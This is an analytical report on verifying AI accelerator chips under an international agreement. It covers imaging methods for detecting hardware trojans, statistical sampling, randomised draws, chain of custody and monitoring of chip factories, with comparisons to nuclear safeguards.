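A square micrometre of SMIC's N+3 process can hold more than 100 transistors, or about 11 gates. Petrie's whole security block would be less than 20 micrometres wide. An infrared image could confirm that something of the right size was in the right place and that the chip had no unexpected processor or large memory, but it would show almost nothing about the block's logic.

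The method is better at finding hidden memory. Fail Sec Labs photographed the Baochip-1x in infrared with a laser microscope that is far more expensive than Huang's equipment and gives sharper pictures. The images show the circuits for each memory column, so an extra column would be visible, but they don't show single memory cells. Huang writes that even a simple home IRIS set-up would reveal an extra block. An extra row is harder to see. If an attacker could redesign the memory inside the factory, Huang puts the chance of detection at about even. Inspection would reduce the possible hidden storage from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, which is still enough for a copy of a secret key.

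Huang intends IRIS to be used with electrical self-tests, because each covers a weakness of the other. A self-test can check the wiring among a few gates, which the camera can't see. To fake the result, a trojan needs extra circuits, and the camera limits how much room there is for them. Designers can make faking harder by having the self-test combine values from normal operation into a checksum, so that a trojan has to store those values too. Huang roughly estimates that at 28 nanometres, a few bits of this data would make the trojan cover several square micrometres, enough to change the image. Smaller processes would need more data. Huang hopes to prove firm limits later with formal methods.

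The camera can miss changes made only to the wiring. bunnie gives the example of a circuit for AES-256, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in 14 rounds. A small change to the connections could make the circuit discard the work of all but two rounds. The circuit would still encrypt and decrypt, take the same time and use about the same power. It would also look the same in the picture, because the attacker had added no gates. Inspectors could catch this particular change by loading a known key and checking the encrypted output, but not if the only key was a secret inside the chip.

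IRIS may not work on Chinese AI chips. Some factories start with heavily doped wafers that scatter too much infrared light, and Huang's slides list SMIC as a possible example. A photograph of one Ascend die would settle this. Chips with power wiring on the back would also block the light.

### Reading logic states with a laser

A laser can show which transistors are switched on, so it can find an inactive trojan. Krachenfels and colleagues stop the chip's clock, make its supply voltage ripple 80,000 times a second, and scan the back of the chip with a laser. The ripple changes how much light each transistor reflects, and the change depends on whether the transistor is on or off.

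The method was tested on three FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Two were made with 28 nanometre processes and one with a 20 nanometre process. The images revealed changes as small as one bit in the table that defines a single logic element. They also revealed two trojans from a public collection, one with six extra gates and another with a small counter. Two images of the same clean design showed no clear differences.

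Krachenfels and colleagues added the trojans by reconfiguring the chips, not by altering the silicon. They also had a snapshot of the honest design for comparison, taken with the clock stopped at the same point. For ordinary chips, they expect that inspectors could compare the transistor positions with the layout and would not need a clean chip. They think the laser might even reveal changes in doping, which Huang considers invisible to IRIS and to most other kinds of inspection, but they had no manufactured examples to test this on. Changes to the metal wiring could still go undetected.

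The laser spot was about one micrometre wide. A lens pressed against the silicon can improve the resolution to 250 nanometres, which Krachenfels and colleagues consider enough to distinguish single transistors on a 14 nanometre process. On N+3, a square of that width would hold about seven transistors, so their signals would blend.

The scan takes 2 to 5 milliseconds per pixel. At 3 milliseconds per pixel, with pixels 250 nanometres wide, scanning the two compute dies of an Ascend 950 would take about 15 months. Scanning a security block of ten million transistors would take about 70 minutes, and Petrie's much smaller block about 20 seconds. Inspectors could therefore scan the security blocks of many chips, but scanning whole chips would take too long.

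The inspected state would have good reason to object, because researchers have used the same technique to read a secret key from a chip's memory. Inspectors could avoid the problem by scanning chips before anyone loads keys onto them.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show the wiring that infrared light misses. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, building-sized machines that produce intense X-ray beams. In a technique called ptychography, the beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer combines these patterns into an image. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

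A Swiss-led team achieved the best published resolution, 4 nanometres, in 2024 on a commercial chip of the 7 nanometre class. That would be fine enough to resolve the 16 nanometre wires of N+3. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*). Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today (2024), though an upgraded synchrotron could in theory do it in one.

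A related technique, laminography, tilts the sample so that the chip can stay in one piece. It still requires preparation: Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a trade magazine, reports that researchers polished the silicon of a 16 nanometre chip down to a thickness of 20 micrometres. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021), in *Chip Scan*, give these figures for that chip:

| Area scanned | Resolution | Scanning time |
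|---|---|---|
| Square 300 micrometres wide | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| Circle 40 micrometres wide | 19 nm | 60 hours |

The team compared part of the lowest wiring layer with the layout and found that the connections matched. It then put a false pattern into the layout file, and software found the mismatch. This shows that inspectors can compare X-ray images with an approved layout instead of a golden chip (a trusted reference chip), although the team did not report how many small changes the software would miss.

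The method is far too slow for a whole AI chip. At the finer resolution, one instrument would need more than 4,000 years to scan both compute dies of an Ascend 950. Holler and colleagues projected that better X-ray sources and optics could increase the useful beam ten-thousandfold. If scanning sped up by the same factor, the job would take about five months. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods were still not fast enough for large-scale chip inspection.

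Petrie's security block would fit inside a single 40 micrometre circle, so imaging it would take 60 hours. However, a resolution of 19 nanometres is too coarse to separate N+3's narrowest wires reliably. Reconstructing the image takes more time. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports scanning a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nanometre chip in 12.5 hours, but the conventional first stage of reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors.

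Laboratory instruments are easier to access but have coarser resolution. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, describe a machine at NIST that achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres on a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the laboratory's previous detector. The researchers think less than two hours would have been enough. They had to thin the silicon to less than 9 micrometres and coat it with platinum. The resolution is much too coarse for N+3.

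X-rays can also damage a chip. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis (2025)* classes even a laboratory X-ray scan of a packaged phone chip as destructive because of the radiation. Inspectors should probably run further tests on heavily exposed chips before returning them to service.

### Accelerators with memory and a cooler attached

In a typical AI accelerator, the compute dies lie face down on a connecting layer called an interposer, with stacks of memory beside them. Their backs face up towards a cooler, which often has a metal lid beneath it. This orientation suits infrared and laser inspection once the cooler is off.

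| Method | Can it work on the finished accelerator? |
|---|---|
| Wafer inspection and probe tests | No, the factory must do them before packaging |
| Power comparison | Yes, with the cooler attached, but measuring the security block alone requires a separate power contact |
| Emission comparison | Only weakly with the cooler and lid in the way |
| IRIS | Possibly for the compute dies, after removing the cooler, lid and thermal paste |
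| Laser imaging | In principle for the compute dies, after removing the cooler, lid and some capacitors |
| Synchrotron X-rays | No, inspectors would have to separate and thin the die |

Laser imaging would be especially awkward. The method needs a ripple in the supply voltage, which capacitors on the circuit board smooth out, so Krachenfels and colleagues had to remove the larger ones. An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts has many more capacitors, some of them inside the package. Stopping the clock removes most of the heat, but a large chip still leaks enough current to need some cooling while the laser scans it.

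None of these imaging methods could properly examine the memory. Infrared light might reach the top die in a stack, but that die's metal layers would hide the dies below. The controllers usually sit in the bottom die, so this would be a serious gap if Huawei used its planned custom memory. Huawei's stacked compute dies would create the same problem.

Ordinary laboratory X-rays can still show how the package was put together. *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray* (Gelb, Gul and colleagues, 2026) describes microscopes from the equipment maker Applied Materials that automatically find misaligned joints and tiny gaps. Similar images could reveal an extra die or antenna, but could not reveal changes to a few gates.

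Inspectors would therefore do better to examine bare dies, after the factory cuts the wafer and before the packaging plant adds the memory and lid. They would then need a way to confirm that the finished accelerators contain the dies they examined.

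## How many chips to sample, and how to choose them

No non-destructive method can search a million chips for a change of a few gates, so inspectors have to destroy some chips and draw conclusions about the rest. The sample must be large enough to include an altered chip if there are any, and the inspected state must have no influence over which chips inspectors choose.

### The chance of picking an altered chip

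Suppose the state has altered *n* chips and inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*. Any one altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If the state had altered 1,000 devices, the probability that the sample included none of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the probability that none of the altered devices is sampled.

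Multiplying *p* by *n* gives the average number of altered chips in a sample, which is 1 in this example. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one, the average has to be about 3. Inspectors can therefore estimate the sample size they need by dividing the total number of chips by the number altered and multiplying by three.

In practice they would take a fixed number of chips and never pick the same one twice. If they take *s* chips from a total of *N*, the exact chance of missing every altered chip is the number of possible samples with no altered chip, divided by the number of all possible samples:

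*C(N − n, s) / C(N, s)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agency uses the same calculation for containers of uranium and plutonium. To plan inspections, the agency uses an approximation, *s = N(1 − β^(1/n))*, where *β* is the chance of a miss that it will accept. This is the first formula solved for the sampling rate. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the approximation exceeds the exact sample size by at most three in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

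### A year's output of 800,000 chips

Huawei made an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to examine from a hypothetical year's output of that size to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the alteration.

| Altered chips | Samples if imaging always succeeds | Samples if imaging succeeds half the time, independently |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 240 | 480 |
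| 1,000 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 24,000 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 207,000 | 414,000 |
| 1 | 760,000 | Impossible |

If 10,000 chips had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy 0.03 per cent of the state's output for a good chance of finding one. If only 100 had been altered, they would have to destroy 3 per cent, which a chip owner would notice. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for commercial buyers. It describes destructive tests as ideal when most chips in a batch have a trojan. But if five chips in a batch of 10,000 had a trojan, it calculates that a buyer would have to destroy 58 per cent of the batch for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

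Microscope time would limit the sample long before the supply of chips did. At the speeds estimated earlier, a 91-beam microscope would need about eight weeks to photograph one layer of an Ascend 950, or 37 years for one layer of 240 chips. If inspectors photographed only a security block of ten million transistors on each chip, a single-beam microscope could photograph one layer of all 240 blocks in about four months.

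Inspectors would probably examine the block on every sampled chip but only a few chips in full. The 95 per cent figure would then apply only to alterations inside the block. If 10,000 chips had a bypass outside the block, inspectors who examined ten chips in full would have a 12 per cent chance of finding it.

Quicker tests can make up some of the difference. The IAEA applies up to three measurement methods to each group of items, using the most accurate method on the fewest items. Suppose a quick electrical test detects only one altered chip in ten, but inspectors can run it on 2,000 chips. If the year's output includes 10,000 altered chips, the test has an 8 per cent chance of missing them all. Complete imaging of 60 other chips has a 47 per cent chance of missing them all. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both methods miss them is only about 4 per cent.

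### Misses that repeat on every chip

Some misses are independent from one chip to the next. A speck of dust may hide an altered cell on one chip, but dust is unlikely to hide the same cell on another. The IAEA's formula and the right-hand column of the table both assume errors of this kind. Each additional altered chip in the sample gives the laboratory another chance to find the alteration, so a larger sample makes up for poor imaging.

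Inspection can also miss an alteration on every chip examined. If the factory changes only the doping of some transistors, every altered chip may look normal under the microscope. Cankaya describes such trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. Examining 24,000 chips instead of 240 would then only produce more images that match the layout.

The difference is large even when the average success rate is the same. Let *b* be the chance that the laboratory's method is blind to whatever alteration the state chose. If the method otherwise never fails, the chance of detection is:

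*P = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)*

If *b* is one half and 10,000 chips are altered, 480 samples give just under a 50 per cent chance of detection, and no larger sample can raise it above 50 per cent. When misses were independent at the same average rate, 480 samples gave a 95 per cent chance.

A careful state would look for an alteration that the laboratory always misses. According to Cankaya, an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas of the inspection system. The state could photograph its own altered chips with the same model of microscope and use only the alterations that the images didn't reveal. So once the sample is large enough to include several altered chips, inspectors would gain more from adding a different kind of test than from destroying more chips for the same test.

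### How many altered chips the state would need

The right sample size depends on what the state hopes to gain by altering chips. As a rough illustration, a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A secret training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore take 10,000 altered chips 90 days, and a sample of about 240 chips would be enough to catch it. If the state spread the same run over two and a half years, it would need only 1,000 altered chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 2,400.

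Smaller violations need fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a few chips could be enough to break the rules by fine-tuning or running a model, though only on a small scale. Destroying a random sample of chips to inspect them would not help against a state that wants to leak a model through a single altered chip, so inspectors would have to rely on non-destructive checks that can cover every chip.

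The number of chips needed for training may also fall as developers find more efficient methods. An agreement that sets a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, would then need a lower one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect a lower threshold to do little damage to the monitoring of declared chips, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. This holds if the monitoring on every chip is sound. If the evidence for that comes from a sample, inspectors need a sample ten times larger when the number of chips a violator needs falls tenfold.

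Negotiators would have to turn these considerations into fixed numbers. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers identified four numbers in the 1970s that nuclear inspections required: the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) report in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that the agency's goal for low-enriched uranium was a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within a year.

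Aiming for a 50 per cent chance of detection would reduce the sample needed to detect 10,000 altered chips from 240 to 56. That chance would deter cheating only if the state's loss from being caught were more than twice what it hoped to gain.

A state could also spread its altered chips across several models or designers. In an example from Bevill and colleagues with three groups of uranium cylinders, inspectors had at least a 13.2 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from any single group. The state could reduce that chance to 11.2 per cent by taking some material from each of two groups. Chip inspectors can remove much of this advantage by sampling every model at the same rate. If imaging works equally well on all models, the state's chance of escaping detection then depends only on the total number of altered chips. Inspectors should sample more powerful models at a higher rate, because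 the state would need fewer of those chips.

Randomness can also help after sampling. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random collection of chips, so that nobody can buy up an altered batch. Suppose the state wants 10,000 altered chips in one data centre that receives 160,000 of the year's 800,000 chips. With random deliveries, it would have to alter about 50,000 of the year's chips, and inspectors would need fewer than 50 samples for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. The benefit disappears if the state can secretly swap chips between sites afterwards.

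### Registering the chips and drawing the sample

Chips have to be registered before the sample is drawn, in a registry that ties each entry to one physical chip. If the state could add or remove entries after the draw, it could keep altered chips out of the sample.

Nuclear inspectors have tested a way to fix the list in advance. In 1993 a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States made daily declarations through a computer "mailbox", before its staff knew whether inspectors would come to check them, and had to keep newly declared items available for an agreed time. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* reports that IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits over six months.

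A long holding time burdens the factory, but a shorter one requires more visits. Boyer and colleagues calculated that, for a 50 per cent chance of detection at an enrichment plant, inspectors could make 6 visits a year with a 32-day holding time, 10 with 20 days, or 18 with 11 days. They favoured 10 to 14 visits a year.

At a chip factory, this schedule of ten random visits would miss a batch held for 20 days a little more than half the time. A state that put all its altered chips into one such batch would go undetected at least that often, however many chips inspectors took on each visit. Chips are small enough to store easily, so the factory could instead hold each week's output until inspectors had drawn from it. At 800,000 chips a year, that means holding about 15,400 chips and giving up five of them each week.

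Inspectors should also draw chips individually rather than by the wafer. If each wafer yielded 100 chips, 10,000 altered chips could all come from 100 of the year's 8,000 wafers. A sample of 240 chips from three randomly chosen wafers would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

The draw can use commit and reveal. Each side secretly picks a number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and add them together. Suppose the numbers are 512,340 and 655,021. The sum is 1,167,361, and subtracting 800,000 leaves 367,361, so inspectors take the chip at that position in the register. The result is random if either side picked its number at random. In practice the numbers would be far longer, because anyone could try all 800,000 possibilities to find the one that matched the hash. Software would then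 expand the combined number into the full list of chips to inspect.

A joint draw keeps the inspected state from knowing which chips to prepare, as would letting the inspecting state choose alone. But a joint draw also protects the inspected state from a rival that wants a particular chip, perhaps one the rival's agents have tampered with. Third countries can check the draw too, which would help if a finding later led to sanctions.

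In commit and reveal, whoever reveals last can work out the result early and refuse to continue, which *RANDGENER* (2023) calls the last-revealer attack. If a fair draw would catch the state 95 per cent of the time, one refusal followed by a new draw would raise its chance of escape from 5 to almost 10 per cent. Ten refusals would raise it to 43 per cent. An agreement could treat any refusal as a violation, but the state might blame a failed connection.

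A better remedy is to add a third number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) requires each beacon output to be unique, unpredictable before its scheduled time, and verifiable by anyone afterwards. The Ethereum blockchain's built-in random values don't meet these requirements because some participants can bias them. Both states would reveal their numbers before the beacon published its own, so neither would know the result in time to benefit from refusing to reveal its number. Even a state that secretly controlled the beacon could not predict the other side's number when it committed to its own.

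### From the storeroom to the laboratory

Once the draw is public, the inspected state knows which chips it would need to swap, so inspectors should be in the storeroom, with the exits under watch, before the draw takes place. Operators of enrichment plants agreed to let inspectors into the most sensitive halls within two hours, and Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras to catch anyone removing cylinders in the meantime. The same delay would give a state ample time to swap a few chips.

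For chips already in data centres, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample by identifier and that the operator provide access to those chips. Having inspectors remove the chips themselves would be safer.

Inspectors should not excuse even a few missing chips, although some chips do fail or get lost. If 10,000 of the 800,000 chips were altered, a sample of 240 would contain three of them on average, giving a 95 per cent chance of detection. If inspectors excused up to five absences, the state could make every altered chip in most samples disappear after the draw, and the chance of detection would fall to about 8 per cent. Operators should therefore report failed chips before the draw and keep them available for inspection.

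Arms-control researchers have studied how to protect equipment after inspectors select it. A state will not let foreign inspectors take apart equipment that has measured its warheads. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe a way around this. The host builds several identical copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and another to take home and examine. The examination is evidence about the measuring copy only if the inspectors know that nobody has altered either copy since they chose them. The paper warns that random selection is often "viewed as a panacea", although it mainly moves the difficulty from examining equipment to guarding it.

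Chips raise the same difficulty. bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* points out that a destructive check separates the time of checking from the time of use. Inspectors have to guard the sampled chips on the way to the laboratory and need assurance that nobody alters or swaps the chips left behind.

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) describe who must guard each copy of the measurement system. The host watches the copy that will take the measurements from the host's final check until the inspection. The inspectors watch that copy from the moment of selection, and watch the other copy until it reaches their laboratory. Spare copies stay under joint seal. They add that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood, and that guarding everything can become cumbersome and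 expensive. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

The two sides could photograph each sample chip in the storeroom, measure its electrical behaviour, and seal it in a container that neither can open alone. Staff from both sides would travel with it, break the seals together, and repeat the measurements before anyone dissolves the chip's package. Chips are small and easy to swap, so the measurements matter as much as the seals. Inspectors could take twice as many chips as they plan to examine and keep half under joint seal in case of a dispute.

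### When the two sides dispute a finding

If the laboratory finds an extra gate in a security block, the inspected state could call it a manufacturing defect, accuse the laboratory of swapping the chip, or say that someone forged the image, and by then the chip may no longer exist.

Participants in a workshop on secure processors discussed this problem in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*. They considered stopping the examination halfway, so that the remains could support an accusation. But a chip normally proves its identity with a secret key, which a half-destroyed chip can no longer use. They suggested identifying the remains by a watermark in the hardware instead. They also suggested doing the analysis in public, as in some election recounts.

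In a treaty laboratory, technicians from both sides could attend every examination and keep a copy of each picture and its hash as the microscope produced it. Analysts would have to check each layer before anyone removed it. If they saw something suspicious, they would stop so that the other side could photograph the same spot with its own microscope. This would slow the work considerably, so the two sides might reserve it for the security block.

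The workshop also proposed planting deliberately altered chips among the samples to catch a careless or lazy laboratory. The manufacturer would commit to a list of these chips beforehand and reveal it after the laboratory reported its results. Under a treaty, though, the inspected state would make the test chips, so it could list an ordinary chip as altered and then accuse the laboratory of missing the alteration. Inspectors could guard against this by keeping some of the test chips from each batch to examine later.

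False alarms would be common without a second check. If the laboratory wrongly flagged one chip in 100, a sample of 240 would produce at least one false accusation 91 per cent of the time. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the laboratory would have to wrongly flag no more than about one chip in 4,700. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating an alarm until it is found to be either error or malice.

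The most persuasive step would be to find the same alteration in other chips. If the factory used a separate mask, every chip from the same wafer should have the extra gate, so the register should record which wafer each chip came from. Analysts would know where to look, so they could photograph only that spot on hundreds of other chips, or scan it with a laser if a laser could detect the alteration.

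If inspectors find a chip that the state really did alter, there are probably many more. If the state had altered only one of 800,000 chips, a sample of 240 would include it just 0.03 per cent of the time. If the neighbouring chips and a larger second sample all turned out normal, a defect or an exchanged chip would become the more likely explanation.

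## Monitoring the chip factory

A register that ties each chip to its wafer depends on the factory's records, which a laboratory cannot check by examining finished chips. A microscope can show that one die matches the approved layout, but not how many wafers the factory started, whether it printed some of them with other masks, or where the remaining dies went. Inspectors can check this only in the factory, during the roughly three months it takes to make an advanced wafer.

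Factory access can also make the laboratory's work easier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting a sample of chips midway through production. Each layer is briefly exposed on the wafer's surface before the factory covers it with the next one. If inspectors withdraw a wafer then, they can photograph the layer without delayering anything. The weakness, as with parallel imaging, is that they would need a different wafer for each layer and so would not see every layer of any one chip.

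### Controlling the masks

One set of masks can print thousands of wafers. If inspectors know that a set matches the approved layout and that the factory used no other, they have evidence about every die printed from it, which they could not get from any practical sample of finished chips.

Masks are also easier to examine than chips. They carry the pattern at four times its printed size, and inspection doesn't destroy them. Mask makers already compare each new mask with its data file, because a flaw in the mask would reappear on every wafer. Inspectors could repeat that comparison on their own machine. They would have to check the whole mask, since it may hold two or more copies of the die and a cheater could alter only one.

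Mask checks could also expose some trojans that microscopes miss. A factory normally has to alter a mask to change the doping of a few chosen transistors, because the mask controls which areas receive the added impurities. The altered transistors may look normal in the finished chip, but the altered mask would differ from its design file.

Comparing masks with the approved layout is difficult because masks carry the factory's adjusted version of it. SMIC also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to build up its finest patterns in several steps. A mask may therefore look very different from the layer it helps to make. Reviewers would first have to confirm that the factory's adjusted file produces the approved layout, and inspectors would then compare the mask with that file.

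Inspectors then have to make sure that the factory uses the masks they checked. The two sides could keep the masks in a store that neither can open alone, and inspectors could record each mask's identifier as it enters a lithography machine. A dishonest factory might keep a duplicate set with the same identifiers and swap in one of those masks during a production run. To catch this, inspectors need the right to stop a machine without warning and re-examine the mask inside it. These measures would not protect against a tool that writes patterns directly onto a wafer without a mask. Such tools are slow, but a state could still use one if it needed only a few altered chips.

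### Counting wafers and dies

Accounting for dies works like accounting for nuclear material. Everything that enters the factory has to leave it by a known route or still be there:

*dies started = dies on scrapped wafers + rejected dies + samples + good dies + unexplained difference*

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size of an Ascend 950 compute die. Suppose a factory starts 31,000 wafers in a year, scraps 1,000 of them whole, and reports that half the dies on the rest pass their tests. For simplicity, assume it ends the year with as many unfinished wafers as it had at the start.

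| Entry | Dies |
|---|---|
| Started (31,000 wafers) | 4,340,000 |
| On scrapped wafers | 140,000 |
| Rejected after testing | 2,100,000 |
| Taken by inspectors | 500 |
| Good dies sent for packaging | 2,099,500 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 |

Each Ascend 950 needs two compute dies, so the good ones would make about 1.05 million chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

The books would still balance if the factory had lied about its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose 51 per cent of the dies passed and the factory reported 50. It could list the extra 42,000 good dies as rejects and use them to make 21,000 undeclared chips, without changing any number in the table. To hide 10,000 chips, it would need to understate the yield by only about half a percentage point.

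Outsiders cannot predict yield nearly that well. A common approximation is *Y = e^(−AD)*, where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the average number of serious defects per unit of area. For a die of 4 square centimetres, a yield of 50 per cent implies about 0.17 defects per square centimetre. If inspectors' estimate of *D* could be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the true yield could be from 47 to 54 per cent. That is a difference of nearly 300,000 dies, enough for more than 140,000 chips. Past yields would also be a poor guide, because yields usually rise as a factory gains experience with a process, and SMIC's N+3 is new.

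Inspectors should therefore count the rejected dies rather than infer their number from the yield. If the factory had to hand over all 2.1 million, the theft of 20,000 would leave the count 20,000 short. The factory could replace the stolen dies with scrap from other wafers, so it would be safer to count whole wafers before anyone saws them apart. The example has only 30,000 wafers, each with a laser-marked identifier on its surface.

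Inspectors could also retest some rejects before the factory could remove any. If 20,000 of the 2.1 million rejects worked, a random sample of 315 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one working die. One working die wouldn't prove fraud, since borderline dies sometimes fail one test and pass the next, but an unusually high number would justify a closer look.

Many rejects are also still usable. A die with a few faulty arithmetic cores can do most of the computation of a fully working one, and a die that failed because of its security block might have perfect arithmetic. The inspected state could find such dies very useful, so the factory shouldn't be free to sell or store them.

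Other measurements give only a rough upper limit on the factory's total output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating the maximum from floor area or the number of lithography machines. Suppose a machine can expose 200 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 40 exposures. Running without a break, it would complete about 44,000 wafers a year. If inspectors knew only that it ran between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, their estimate would be uncertain by nearly 9,000 wafers, or about 300,000 chips at 35 chips per wafer. They would notice if the factory doubled its output, but not if it made 10,000 extra chips. Those would take fewer than 300 wafers, which fit into a dozen of the 25-wafer boxes that factories use.

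How precise the monitoring must be depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Huawei's chips average about 0.6 H100-equivalents each, so the 35 chips from a single wafer would exceed that limit. No statistical balance could reliably reveal the loss of one wafer in 30,000, so inspectors would have to track each wafer individually.

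The chip industry is developing records that would help. *Silicon Provenance*, from the trade association SEMI, describes a digital record that follows a chip from raw wafer to finished device, with signatures tying the design files and manufacturing data to the final silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a scheme in which the factory issues a certificate for each wafer under the authority of the customer that designed the chip. This protects an honest customer from a careless or dishonest factory. Under a treaty, however, Huawei would be the customer and SMIC the factory, and the Chinese government could instruct both to sign a false record. Inspectors would have to check that the wafer was there at each step and then add their own signature.

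### Locks, resident inspectors and sealed boxes

Aarne and Petrie propose measures for overseeing production, mainly for a separate security processor that would sit beside the AI chip. Most of these measures could also apply to a chip like the Ascend, whose security block would be on the same die.

The first measure is to lock the manufacturing equipment so that it makes only the approved design. A representative of the international body would have to authorise anything else. This would stop a manager from running an unapproved design overnight, but if the factory's owner had government backing, its engineers, who maintain the machines, could learn to bypass the lock or could finish the work on an unregistered machine. The measure also works best in a factory that makes only one product. SMIC makes phone processors on the same process as AI chips, so inspectors would have to approve new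 designs regularly and check that none of them was a disguised AI chip.

Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping staff from each major bloc on site at all times, perhaps one person per bloc. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so the cost is small. Resident inspectors can notice things that no instrument is set up to detect, such as a closed corridor or an unscheduled shift. But advanced factories move wafers in sealed boxes on overhead tracks, and one person could not follow thousands of boxes. The owner could also keep sensitive work away from the inspector by citing safety or trade secrets. Inspectors would need the right to reach any part of the production line within minutes.

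Cameras can cover many more places and leave a recording that both sides can review. They are good at detecting movement, such as a box leaving the line between two steps or someone carrying a mask out of the store, but they can't show what is printed on a wafer. The owner could exploit blind spots, stage power failures or feed false pictures into a camera it controlled. Inspectors should therefore install their own cameras and recount the wafers after any gap in the recording.

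The proposal also includes background checks on factory staff for links to intelligence agencies. These checks could expose a foreign agent in a private company, but they are of little use when the factory's own government is the suspect. That government would control most of the records an investigator would need, and it could give orders to employees with no such links.

After production, a random process would assign every security processor to one of several sites for testing, so the factory could not send altered chips to a tester it had bribed. This helps only if the inspected state does not control every site. If one of four sites is independent and the state has altered ten chips, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one altered chip goes to the independent site. That site would still have to recognise the alteration, and ordinary electrical tests can easily miss an inactive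 trojan.

Tamper-evident packaging would protect the chips as they move between sites. The IAEA uses seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material, and inspectors examine them for signs of opening. A good seal would reveal a hurried swap by a driver or warehouse worker. But a government laboratory could spend months practising how to open and replace seals, and a seal would not reveal a swap made before the chips were packed. Inspectors should apply the seals themselves and keep the journeys short.

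Finally, Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would stop the factory from reporting good dies as rejects and secretly selling them. The facility would have to count and identify the dies before crushing them, because afterwards nobody could tell real rejects from scrap silicon. If the inspected state ran the facility, it could remove the useful dies first, so both sides would have to watch.

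Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, interfere with the random assignment, control a test site, and then escape the final sampling. They call this "extremely difficult", even for a small number of chips. That seems right for a criminal group or a few corrupt employees. If five independent measures each had an even chance of stopping an altered chip, only about 3 per cent of such chips would pass all five. But if a government controlled four of the measures, half would pass, so adding foreign staff to a measure matters more than adding another measure that the inspected state runs.

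Attacking the system is one way to find out how well it works. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing the oversight procedures and paying outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to get a compromised chip through production. Keeping the procedures secret would achieve little, since the states most likely to cheat would already know them as members of the agreement.

### The missile-plant precedent

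States have accepted permanent foreign inspectors at sensitive factories before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. American inspectors watched a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, which still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah.

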